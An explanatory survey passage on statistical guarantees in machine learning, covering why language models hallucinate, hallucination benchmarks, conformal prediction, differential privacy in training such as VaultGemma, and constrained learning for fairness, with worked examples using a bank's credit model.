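Reinforcement learning can worsen calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the four letters matched how often each was right, and afterwards they matched less well. A likely reason is that a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one is not a proper score. If A is right with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, a model that picks them in those proportions gets an average reward of 0.52, while one that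 always picks A gets 0.6. Maximising the reward therefore drives the model's probability for A towards 1.

### How pretraining produces false statements

A language model's confidence also shows in whether it answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations, and argue that pretraining with log loss produces them even if the training text contains no errors.

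Their proof compares generating statements with classifying them. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors. Build a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as in the training text, and half are random errors. Then use the language model as a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Kalai and colleagues prove that

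$$\text{rate of generated errors} \;\ge\; 2\times(\text{misclassification rate}) - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and their total probability in the training text.

Each error the classifier accepts has a probability above $1/|E|$ under the model, so if it accepts a tenth of all errors, the model generates errors at least a tenth of the time. The classifier may also reject some valid statements, which have a certain total probability in the training text. If $\delta$ is small, the model gives about the same total probability to all rejected statements, valid or not. The valid ones can receive at most $|V|/|E|$ in total, so the rest goes to errors.

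Log loss keeps $\delta$ small for the same reason it favours calibration. If $\delta$ were large, scaling the probabilities of all accepted statements up or down would lower the loss, and training should already have made that change in a flexible model.

For birthdays, $|V|/|E|$ is small because each person has 364 wrong dates. If someone's birthday is not in the training text, no classifier can pick out the right one. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how often this happens. The share of training statements whose fact appears only once is roughly the chance that the next statement will concern a fact not seen before. If the training text would give a date for an unseen birthday, a model that imitates the text also gives one, and is nearly always wrong. So if 20 per cent of birthday statements concern a birthday that appears once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent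 of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Vempala, had a similar result without prompts or the option of answering "I don't know".

The exact theorem subtracts $(35+6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of training statements. For a perfectly calibrated model, this reduces the guaranteed minimum error rate from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent with a million statements, or about 18 per cent with 100 million. The theorem covers only arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. Other errors come from the model itself. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that spells the word out first, correctly counted one.

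A finished product can still avoid hallucinating. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, and says "I don't know" to everything else, never states a falsehood if the database is correct. But it would imitate the training text poorly, so it would have a high log loss.

### Does grading keep models guessing?

Training after pretraining could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. They propose that each question state a confidence threshold $t$, and that a wrong answer lose $t/(1-t)$ points. With $t=0.9$, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected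 score only if the chance of being right exceeds 90 per cent. They want the mainstream tests to adopt this scoring, because developers who compete on those tests can ignore a separate hallucination test.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2023 framework has no notion of truth apart from the training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper largely avoids this problem by separating valid statements from errors directly. However, its argument about grading relies on incentives and a survey of benchmarks, and it includes no experiment that changed the grading and measured the effect. Developers can also reward abstention in training regardless of how public tests score it.

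Measured differences between leading models suggest that some of them do. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis runs. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. This rate measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer. The November figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the late October figures come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

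| Model | Effort setting | Date | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 17 November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | Maximum | 17 November 2026 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | Late October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | Late October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Medium | Autumn 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | Late October 2026 | 4% |

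All these companies compete on the same public benchmarks, so the benchmarks cannot force a model to guess. Gemini 4 Carbon even led Artificial Analysis's overall index on its release, with a rate of 11 per cent. That index penalises guessing to some extent, because it gives accuracy on these questions a weight of 10 per cent and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5 per cent (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The hallucination score covers only the questions a model does not get right, so it matters more than its weight suggests. If a model answers 60 per cent correctly and never guesses, a wrong guess would lower its index score by 1.25 times as much as a right one would raise it, so guessing would help only above 56 per cent confidence. But another 10 per cent of the index comes from a version of Humanity's Last Exam, which Kalai and colleagues list among the tests that give no credit for "I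 don't know".

A model can have a high hallucination rate and still answer most questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum effort, had the highest accuracy on the benchmark, 79 per cent, and the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore answered about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly and left about 9 per cent unanswered or only partly answered. Its hallucination rate was about 57 per cent because wrong answers made up 12 of the 21 per cent it did not get right. A small model, LFM3-1.7B, had a rate of 8 per cent. Users who can check the answers would probably prefer Fable, but others might prefer a model that abstains more.

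The figures also depend heavily on the measure. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own hallucination figure for GPT-6 Astra was 4.2 per cent, which the company changed to 2 per cent on launch day. Artificial Analysis replaced some of its questions in October, so its September rates are not directly comparable with those in the table.

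### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single prediction with a set of possible outcomes. It guarantees how often the set contains the true outcome, called its coverage, without relying on the loss, the grading or the model. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works as follows when the bank wants 90 per cent coverage.

1. The bank trains its model in any way it likes, then leaves it unchanged.
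2. It takes 999 other applicants whose outcomes it knows, the calibration cases.
3. For each, it calculates a misfit, such as one minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened.
4. It sorts the 999 misfits and takes the 900th smallest as the threshold.
5. For a new applicant, it calculates the misfit that each possible outcome would have, and puts every outcome at or below the threshold into the set.

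The bank's calibrated scores are 0.9 for the low-debt half of applicants and 0.3 for the rest, so about 45 per cent of the misfits are 0.1, 35 per cent are 0.3, 15 per cent are 0.7 and 5 per cent are 0.9. The threshold, the 900th smallest misfit, is therefore almost certainly 0.7. For a low-debt applicant, repayment has a misfit of 0.1 and default has a misfit of 0.9, so the set contains only repayment. For a heavily indebted applicant, the misfits are 0.7 and 0.3, so the set contains both outcomes and in effect gives the bank no prediction.

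The guarantee holds if the new applicant and the other 999 are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which the 1,000 cases could have arrived is equally likely. The new applicant's true misfit is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The set contains the true outcome exactly when that rank is 900 or lower, which has a probability of 90 per cent. Ties can only raise this probability, and in the example they raise it to 95 per cent.

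The proof does not depend on how the bank trained the model or whether the model is any good. A model that gave everyone a probability of 0.5 would have perfect coverage, because every set would contain both outcomes. Training still matters because it determines how informative the sets are.

Exchangeability is a slightly weaker assumption than independent draws from one distribution, but it fails in the same situations. The bank knows outcomes only for people it lent to, so its calibration cases are not exchangeable with all applicants. If a recession cut repayment among low-debt applicants from 90 to 70 per cent, coverage in the example would fall from 95 to 85 per cent, below the promised 90. Using the model's training data for calibration would also break the assumption, because a model usually fits cases it was trained on better than new ones.

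The 90 per cent is also an average over draws of calibration cases. With 999 cases and no ties, coverage varies from one set to another around 90 per cent, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) studies the coverage a user gets with the data they have.

### No such guarantee for each individual

Coverage is an average over applicants too. In the example, it is 90 per cent for low-debt applicants and 100 per cent for the others, but zero for low-debt applicants who will default. An applicant might reasonably want 90 per cent coverage for people exactly like them. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) notes that exact guarantees of this kind are known to be impossible without assumptions about the distribution. Vovk and colleagues,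 and later Lei and Wasserman, had proved this for features that vary continuously. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) says that any method that achieved such a guarantee would have to give trivial prediction sets.

The reason is similar to the one in the two-futures example in the section on distribution shift. No calibration case has exactly the new applicant's debt share, so the records are consistent with everyone at that value repaying or everyone defaulting. A method that works for every population must therefore include each outcome at least 90 per cent of the time, so most of its sets contain both.

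A less ambitious target is 90 per cent coverage in every group that makes up at least 5 per cent of applicants. The bank can achieve this by setting overall coverage to 99.5 per cent, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most a tenth of its members. But this makes the prediction sets much larger. Barber and colleagues found that even relaxed targets like this are hard to meet with useful sets. For a short list of named groups, the bank can instead run the procedure separately in each group, provided each has enough calibration cases.

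### Risk control and abstention

Giving a set of outcomes is practical when there are only two possibilities or four multiple-choice letters, but an open question to a language model has too many possible answers to list. The user may instead want to limit how often the model gives a wrong answer. *Learn then Test* (2021) presents a method that does this by choosing a setting, such as the confidence below which the model abstains. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) stresses that the result does not depend on the model's quality or the data's distribution.

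Suppose a law firm wants wrong answers to at most 5 per cent of its questions, and has 2,000 typical questions with checked answers. It lists confidence thresholds in advance, from strictest to loosest. Starting with the strictest, it counts the wrong answers and tests whether the true rate could still exceed 5 per cent. With Hoeffding's inequality and 95 per cent confidence, a threshold passes if there are at most 45 wrong answers; an exact binomial test would allow about 83. The firm moves down the list until a threshold fails, then uses the last one that passed. It can choose a threshold with a true rate above 5 per cent only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test. This happens at most 5 per cent of the time, so trying many thresholds does not weaken the guarantee.

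The firm could meet this limit with a model that rarely answers. If the model answers 200 of the 2,000 questions and gets 40 wrong, those errors make up 2 per cent of all questions but 20 per cent of the answers the firm reads. Limiting the second figure is harder, because the threshold also determines which answers count. LEC, a method that Wang, Xu and colleagues published in 2025, addresses this harder problem, both for models that abstain and for systems that pass questions from one model to another.

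Abstention helps only if the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 got about 13 per cent of its answers on the factual benchmark wrong. To reduce this to 5 per cent without losing any right answers, a confidence threshold would have to remove about two-thirds of the wrong ones. If the model's confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, any threshold would remove right and wrong answers in equal proportion, and the error rate would stay at about 13 per cent. The law firm's test would detect this, but only better training or a better measure of confidence could fix it.

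## Why can privacy be guaranteed by the training procedure itself?

A privacy guarantee concerns only how the training procedure treats its own data, and the engineer controls that procedure. The guarantee therefore doesn't require future cases to resemble past ones in some way, as conformal prediction and every other statistical guarantee so far do.

### How a trained model reveals its data

Plain ERM offers no privacy guarantee. In the first section, its published cut-off revealed whether borrower 3 was in the data. Other ERM solutions reveal whole records. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Bassily, Smith and Thakurta, 2014) gives the median as an example. The median minimises the total distance to the data points, and that minimum is always reached at one of them. A bank that publishes its borrowers' median debt share may therefore publish one borrower's exact figure.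 Support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, are often stored as a list of training records.

Language models can memorise training text. *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on the model of that name, describes a test that gives a model 50 tokens from its training data and checks whether it continues with the next 50. On about a million samples, every Gemma model that Google had trained without privacy protection reproduced some of this text, though newer ones did so less often.

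Membership inference is a subtler attack that tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Strong versions train many reference models, some with the record and some without, and compare their losses on the record with the target model's loss. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, attacked models with up to a billion weights this way. The attack worked, but in practical settings its AUC stayed below 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC averages over records, so the attack may still work well on unusual ones. A better attack might also do better on all records.

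### Limiting what any attack can learn

Differential privacy limits every possible attack at once. Let $M$ be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let $Z$ and $Z'$ be any two datasets, one of which has one more record than the other. $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair in either order and every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\mathbb{P}\{M(Z)\in S\} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{P}\{M(Z')\in S\} + \delta$$

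With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, one record can change the probability that training produces any given model by a factor of at most about 2.7, which is the bank's condition for privacy.

The bank can meet this condition by choosing its cut-off partly at random. The exponential mechanism, which Bassily and colleagues use, picks each model with a probability proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon \times \text{total loss}}$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, this gives:

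| Cut-off | Mistakes, with borrower 3 | Probability | Mistakes, without borrower 3 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 7.6% | 2 | 13.9% |
| 20% | 2 | 20.7% | 1 | 37.9% |
| 30% | 1 | 56.4% | 1 | 37.9% |
| 40% | 3 | 7.6% | 3 | 5.1% |
| 50% | 3 | 7.6% | 3 | 5.1% |

No probability changes by a factor of more than 1.83. Suppose someone knows the other seven records and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that borrower 3 is in the data. If the bank publishes a cut-off of 30 per cent, their estimate rises to 60 per cent, whereas under plain ERM it would rise to 100 per cent. With $\varepsilon = 1$, no published model could raise it above 73 per cent.

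This privacy reduces accuracy, because the bank now picks the best rule only 56 per cent of the time. But with 80 borrowers in the same proportions, every rule would make ten times as many mistakes, and the same mechanism would pick the best rule more than 99.99 per cent of the time, because each record would have less influence on the choice.

The $\delta$ allows rare exceptions to the guarantee, which can be serious. Near and Darais (2023) point out in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft that NIST finalised in 2025, that a procedure could publish one randomly chosen person's full record and still satisfy the definition if $\delta$ is above $1/n$. Engineers therefore usually set $\delta$ well below $1/n$.

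*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) highlights two useful properties of the definition. The guarantee holds whatever anyone does with the published model, as long as they don't use the original data again. The total privacy loss from repeated use of the same data can also be bounded. For example, ten analyses with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each have a total $\varepsilon$ of at most 1.

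### Private gradient training

A neural network has too many possible settings for the bank to list the probability of each. Engineers instead use differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which adds noise at each step of gradient descent.

1. The algorithm puts each record into the current batch with a small, fixed probability.
2. It calculates the gradient of the loss for each record separately, and shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$ to length $C$. This is called clipping.
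3. It adds up the clipped gradients, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate of the sum.
4. It divides the result by the expected batch size and uses it to update the weights.
5. It counts the step's privacy loss towards a total, which must stay within the chosen $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

Clipping means one record can move the sum by at most $C$, however unusual the record is. The noise then makes it hard to tell whether the record contributed. Choosing batches at random adds protection, because an attacker does not know which steps used the record.

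Google trained VaultGemma, which has a billion weights, in this way from the start. Each record was a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and training took 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences in each. The noise level $\sigma$ was only 0.61, which would hide little if an attacker knew that a sequence was in a particular batch. But the 13 trillion tokens of training data make up nearly 13 billion sequences, so each had about a one in 25,000 chance of being in any given batch. The accounting tracks the whole probability distribution of the privacy loss, because high and low losses partly cancel out over many steps. Adding up the largest possible loss from every step would still give a total too large to be useful. The resulting guarantee was $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1\times10^{-10}$.

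The batches have to be large because the amount of noise does not depend on their size. Across a billion weights, the noise added in each step has a length of about $0.61 \times \sqrt{10^9} \approx 19{,}000$ times $C$. The clipped gradients of 518,000 sequences can add up to as much as 518,000 times $C$, but those of 5,000 sequences can reach at most 5,000 times $C$, which is much less than the noise. Google Research's model announcement, *VaultGemma*, reports that private training is also less stable and needs much more computation.

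### Why the guarantee needs no test

The proof depends only on the clipping limit, the sampling probability, the noise and the number of steps, all of which the engineer sets. It covers every pair of datasets that differ by one record, so it doesn't matter where the data came from. The guarantee holds even if the bank's records are a biased sample, borrowers influence one another, or a recession follows. It also holds against an attacker who knows every other record, and it doesn't depend on how well the trained model performs.

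Accuracy, fairness and calibration on new applicants depend on who applies and whether they repay, which the bank does not control. The privacy of the training records depends on how the procedure used them, which is fixed once training ends.

Testing the finished model cannot establish this guarantee. A cut-off of 30 per cent is the same rule whether plain ERM or the exponential mechanism chose it, but only the exponential mechanism is private. A test can still reveal a mistake in the proof, the code or the description of the data, because at least one of them must be wrong if membership inference succeeds more often than $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ allow. Google's test found no memorised text in VaultGemma, which is reassuring about the code, but the guarantee does not depend on that result.

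### What privacy costs in accuracy

Bassily and colleagues worked out how much private training must cost when the loss is convex, meaning that it has no valleys in which gradient descent could get stuck above the minimum. Logistic regression is an example. For a model with $p$ weights, scaled so that the average loss can vary by at most about 1, the excess empirical risk in the worst case is of order

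$$\frac{\sqrt{p}}{\varepsilon n}$$

or $p/(\varepsilon n)$ if $\delta = 0$. They prove that noisy gradient descent achieves the first rate, apart from logarithmic factors, and that no private procedure can do better on every dataset.

For a credit score with 100 weights, 10,000 borrowers and $\varepsilon = 1$, the formula gives an added error from privacy of 0.001. Sampling error is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.01, so privacy could add less error than sampling does. Privacy also matters less with more data, because ten times as many borrowers cut the privacy term tenfold but the sampling error only about threefold. However, the bound for noisy gradient descent includes a logarithmic factor, which is about 500 here if $\delta$ is one in a million. The theory is therefore better at showing how the added error changes with $n$, $p$ and $\varepsilon$ than at predicting its size for a particular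 bank.

The privacy guarantee applies to neural networks, but these accuracy bounds do not, because neural networks do not have convex losses. The drop in performance therefore has to be measured. The first three rows below come from *VaultGemma*. The last two come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026), in which each model wrote articles from Wikipedia titles and another language model checked each claim against the real article.

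| Test | VaultGemma (private) | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 XL (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| School science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Correct claims, articles on AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Correct claims, articles on science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

According to Google's report, VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 is probably not due to private training, since Gemma 3 is a newer design. Ramesh and colleagues also tested an ordinary Gemma 2 model trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma. It got about 50 per cent of claims right on both topics, but it has twice as many weights as VaultGemma, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of privacy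 either. On the science articles, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, even though VaultGemma's training data probably included them and GPT-2's ended before any of them were written.

Private training should make it hard to learn a fact that appears in only one record, because learning it would reveal the record. Ramesh and colleagues found that privately trained models state falsehoods instead of leaving such facts out. They also trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without privacy, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With $\varepsilon$ at 13 or below, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. These thresholds probably do not carry over to pretraining, because each pass contained only about 580 statements and a larger dataset needs less noise relative to the signal for the same $\varepsilon$.

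A less demanding option is to take an ordinary pretrained model and make only the fine-tuning private, though the guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), a LLaMA model with about a billion weights scored 90 per cent on a news-classification task after ordinary fine-tuning and 75 per cent after private fine-tuning with $\varepsilon = 3$. Weakening the guarantee to $\varepsilon = 8$ raised this only to 77 per cent. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, June 2026) still cited VaultGemma as proof that private training works at production scale. Training does succeed and the guarantee holds, but the loss of accuracy is large, and Near and Darais note that it tends to be larger for small groups.

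### How to judge a claim of privacy

A company that advertises differential privacy may be guaranteeing very little privacy. Near and Darais consider $\varepsilon \le 1$ strong protection in most cases, but many real systems use values up to 20, and experiments have shown that values near the top of this range do not always protect people. An attacker who starts with a 50 per cent chance of being right could reach at most 88 per cent with $\varepsilon = 2$ and 99.97 per cent with $\varepsilon = 8$, though real attacks may achieve much less. When NIST announced the final guidelines, it said there is "no simple answer" to how to balance privacy and usefulness.

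The value of $\delta$ also needs checking, because it should be well below one over the number of training sequences. VaultGemma's $\delta$ is about one in nine billion, which is not well below one in nearly 13 billion. This matters less than it might seem, because the protection from Gaussian noise weakens gradually, without occasionally exposing a whole record.

The definition of a record can matter more than $\varepsilon$. If the bank counts each monthly payment as a record, $\varepsilon = 1$ protects the fact that someone missed one payment. A five-year loan has 60 payments, so the simple limit for the whole loan is $\varepsilon = 60$, which is too large to give meaningful protection. Near and Darais recommend counting everything about one person as a single record by default. The bank can do this by capping the number of entries per person, but it must then add more noise.

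VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to single sequences. Its training data could include the same document up to seven times, and Google counted each copy separately. With seven copies, the simple limit rises from $\varepsilon = 2$ to $\varepsilon = 14$, which allows probabilities to change by a factor of about 1.2 million. Someone whose address appears on hundreds of web pages has even less protection. Later tests on other text recovered memorised passages from VaultGemma, which repetition could explain even if the guarantee held.

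The code also has to match the proof. If the proof assumes random batches but the program goes through the records in a fixed order, the stated $\varepsilon$ may be wrong. Near and Darais advise against writing privacy software from scratch and recommend well-tested libraries. Every other use of the data needs privacy protection too. VaultGemma's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, was not built privately, so the guarantee does not cover it. Nor does the guarantee for the bank's model protect customers if thieves copy the raw records.

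Even a perfect guarantee of differential privacy leaves out much of what people mean by privacy. It limits what others can learn from a person's own record, but not what they could infer without it. For example, the bank's private model may still show that only 30 per cent of heavily indebted applicants repay, and the bank can use this against an applicant whose record it never had.

*What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (Nanayakkara and Hullman, 2024) describes differential privacy as a potential way to meet legal privacy requirements, but says it can be hard to judge whether it suits a particular case. Data-protection law also governs why an organisation collects personal data, how long it keeps them and whether people can see and correct them. A bank that collected its records unlawfully would still be breaking the law even if it trained a model on them with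 $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

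## Can several requirements be imposed together as constraints?

The bank has to meet all its requirements with one model. A private model is of little use if it misclassifies most of group B, and so is a fair model if a typing error can reverse its decisions. In theory, adding requirements to ERM takes little extra data if some model in the hypothesis class meets them all. Finding such a model is harder, and sometimes none exists.

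### Choosing the data, the model and the loss

Pfau and Jung sort an engineer's options by the three parts of ERM: the data, the hypothesis class and the loss. To make training robust to bad records, they suggest Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones. If the change happens at an error of 1, a mistyped record with an error of 100 adds about 100 to the total loss. Squared loss, scaled to match Huber loss on small errors, would add 5,000, so the record would distort the model much more.

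One suggestion for fairness in credit scoring is to change the data. The bank copies each record, changes the applicant's gender in the copy and keeps everything else the same. Gender then predicts nothing in the training data, so using it doesn't help the model fit that data.

Both steps help, but Huber loss does not cap how far bad records can move a decision, and the copied records do not stop the model from using features correlated with gender. Pfau and Jung acknowledge that ignoring a sensitive attribute is not enough when other features reveal it.

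In special cases, changing the loss does give an exact limit. Suppose the bank fits a linear model with absolute loss, and the sizes of the errors in each feature add up to at most $\eta$ over all the records. The worst-case total loss is then the ordinary total loss plus $\eta$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Minimising this penalised loss therefore minimises the worst case, but only on the training records.

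### Why a penalty does not enforce a limit

When engineers combine several requirements by adding penalties to the loss, learning theory can show that the total on new data will be close to the total on the training data. But Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, point out that such a bound does not show that the model meets any single requirement. Suppose the total is the error rate plus the gap between groups A and B, and the bank can guarantee that it is at most 0.30. The error rate could be 0.25 and the gap 0.05, or the error rate 0.10 and the gap 0.20. Both cases satisfy the guarantee, but if the bank's limit on the gap is 0.10, only the first meets it.

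Pfau and Jung suggest deriving the penalties from the constraints by Lagrangian duality, which gives each constraint a penalty weight. In convex problems, some weight usually leads to the same solution as the constraint. For neural networks there may be no such weight, and the example of the bank's eight borrowers shows how this can happen. Suppose the bank wants to make as few mistakes as possible while keeping the gap to at most one third.

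| Cut-off | Empirical risk | Gap between groups | Risk + 0.5 × gap | Risk + 1 × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.375 | 0.167 | 0.458 | **0.542** |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.417 | 0.583 |
| 30% | 0.125 | 0.5 | **0.375** | 0.625 |
| 40% | 0.375 | 0.167 | 0.458 | **0.542** |
| 50% | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.875 |

The right answer is the 20 per cent cut-off, which makes two mistakes. Training picks the 30 per cent cut-off, which breaks the limit, if the penalty weight is below 0.75, and the 10 or 40 per cent cut-off, each of which makes three mistakes, if the weight is above 0.75. At exactly 0.75, all four cut-offs tie, so no weight singles out the 20 per cent cut-off.

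### Constrained learning

Chamon and Ribeiro keep each requirement separate. Their problem is to find the model that solves

$$
\begin{aligned}
P^* = \min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\;\; & \mathbb{E}_{D_0}[\ell_0(h(x),y)] \\
\text{subject to}\;\; & \mathbb{E}_{D_i}[\ell_i(h(x),y)] \le c_i \quad \text{for each average constraint } i, \\
& \ell_j(h(x),y) \le c_j \quad \text{for almost every case from } D_j, \text{ for each pointwise constraint } j.
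\end{aligned}
$$

For the bank, $D_0$ is the distribution of all applicants. An average constraint could limit the error rate among applicants from group B, whose distribution is $D_1$. A pointwise constraint could require that changing an applicant's gender barely changes their score.

The bank has only samples from these distributions, so the definition of success includes some slack. A class is probably approximately correct constrained (PACC) learnable if, for every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, enough examples from each distribution produce a model that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, meets three conditions:

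- its risk is at most $P^*+\varepsilon$
- each average constraint holds to within $\varepsilon$, so the average is at most $c_i+\varepsilon$
- each pointwise constraint holds except on a set of cases with probability at most $\varepsilon$

Chamon and Ribeiro's theorem is that a class is learnable with constraints exactly when it is learnable without them. The method is constrained ERM, which replaces every expectation with a sample average. If the class has VC dimension $d$, the number of examples needed from each distribution is of order

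$$\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

which is the same as for plain ERM. Uniform convergence explains why the constraints carry over. If every model's sample averages are within $\varepsilon$ of its true averages, a model that meets a limit on the sample can exceed it by at most $\varepsilon$ in reality.

Adding constraints increases the amount of data needed only a little. In a later version of the theory, $m$ constraints multiply the probability of failure, $\delta$, by $3m+2$. Going from one constraint to ten while keeping the overall confidence at 95 per cent therefore requires a smaller $\delta$, which raises $\ln(1/\delta)$ from 4.6 to 6.5. For a class of VC dimension 100, this takes about 2 per cent more data.

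The requirement that the examples come "from each distribution" matters more. Ignoring a constant factor, the formula gives about 41,000 examples when $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$. If group B makes up a twentieth of applicants, the bank has to collect about 820,000 records to get that many from B.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem needs a correction. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two models in which constrained ERM picks the worse one on practically every sample, however large. The better model meets two limits exactly, so chance variation in the sample pushes it over one of them.

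The same thing could happen at the bank. Suppose the error limit in each group is 12 per cent, and the best rule's true error rate is exactly that in both groups. On a large sample, the measured rate in each group is above 12 per cent about half the time, and collecting more data does not change this. The rule therefore breaks at least one limit about three times in four, and the bank has to pick another rule that may be much worse.

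The bank can avoid this by loosening the limit on the sample by the margin of sampling error. With about 15,000 records from each group, a sample limit of 13 per cent keeps the best rule with at least 95 per cent confidence in each group. The definition already allows small violations, so the theorem's main conclusion still holds. But Chamon and colleagues note that tight estimates of the margin are rarely available. A bank that needs the true rate to stay below 12 per cent must instead tighten the sample limit, which may exclude the best rule.

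The corrected theorem still guarantees less than it appears to. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a limit of 12 per cent becomes a guarantee of only 17 per cent. For a pointwise constraint, the model may break the requirement by any amount for 5 per cent of applicants, and those applicants could all belong to the same small group. Large neural networks also have such a high VC dimension that the required number of examples is too large to be practical, as it is for plain ERM.

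The theorem doesn't cover robust risk, because it assumes that each distribution is fixed, while the worst variation of an input depends on the model. This difference matters, since no proper method can robustly learn Montasser's class even though its VC dimension is 1.

The remaining difficulty is computational. Gradient descent often finds a neural network with a low loss, but it has no direct way to enforce the constraints. Even finding one network that meets them all can be hard.

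### Adjusting the penalties during training

Chamon and Ribeiro's practical algorithm goes back to penalties but, like the reductions method for fairness, adjusts their weights after each round of training. It raises the weight of every violated constraint in proportion to the violation and lowers the weights of constraints the model meets with room to spare, but never below zero.

A pointwise constraint has a separate penalty weight for every training record. In practice, engineers update the penalty weights after each pass through the data instead of training to completion in every round.

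On the eight borrowers, with a step size of 1, the penalty weight starts at zero and training produces the 30 per cent cut-off. The gap is one sixth over the limit, so the weight rises by one sixth each round. Once the weight reaches five sixths, training switches to a cut-off of 10 or 40 per cent. The gap is then one sixth under the limit, so the weight falls and training returns to 30 per cent. The algorithm alternates for ever and never produces the 20 per cent cut-off.

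If the bank chose at random between the two alternating rules for each applicant, the expected gap would be one third and the expected number of mistakes would be two, as good as the 20 per cent cut-off. Chamon and colleagues prove that such a random mixture of the models from all rounds is nearly optimal and nearly meets the constraints, given a rich enough class and enough data. For the last model alone, they prove only that the algorithm's estimate of $P^*$ is accurate, not that the model meets any constraint. To use the mixture, the bank would have to store many models, and an applicant's result could depend on which one the bank drew.

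### Fairness and robustness experiments

Chamon and Ribeiro first tested the algorithm on the Adult income data. Reversing gender changed an ordinary small network's prediction for about 8 per cent of people in the test set. A pointwise constraint reduced this to 0.1 per cent. The result is less impressive than it looks because hiding gender from the network would have reduced the figure to zero, as they acknowledge for simple cases like this. The penalty weights are still informative, as about 96 per cent of them ended at zero and the people with the largest ones were more often married, non-white and born outside the United States.

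Researchers imposed 13 average constraints at once on the COMPAS data, covering changes of gender, race and both together. Without the constraints, these changes altered between 3 and 29 per cent of predictions. With the constraints, no change altered more than 0.02 per cent, and accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.9 per cent. Many requirements of the same kind can therefore be compatible.

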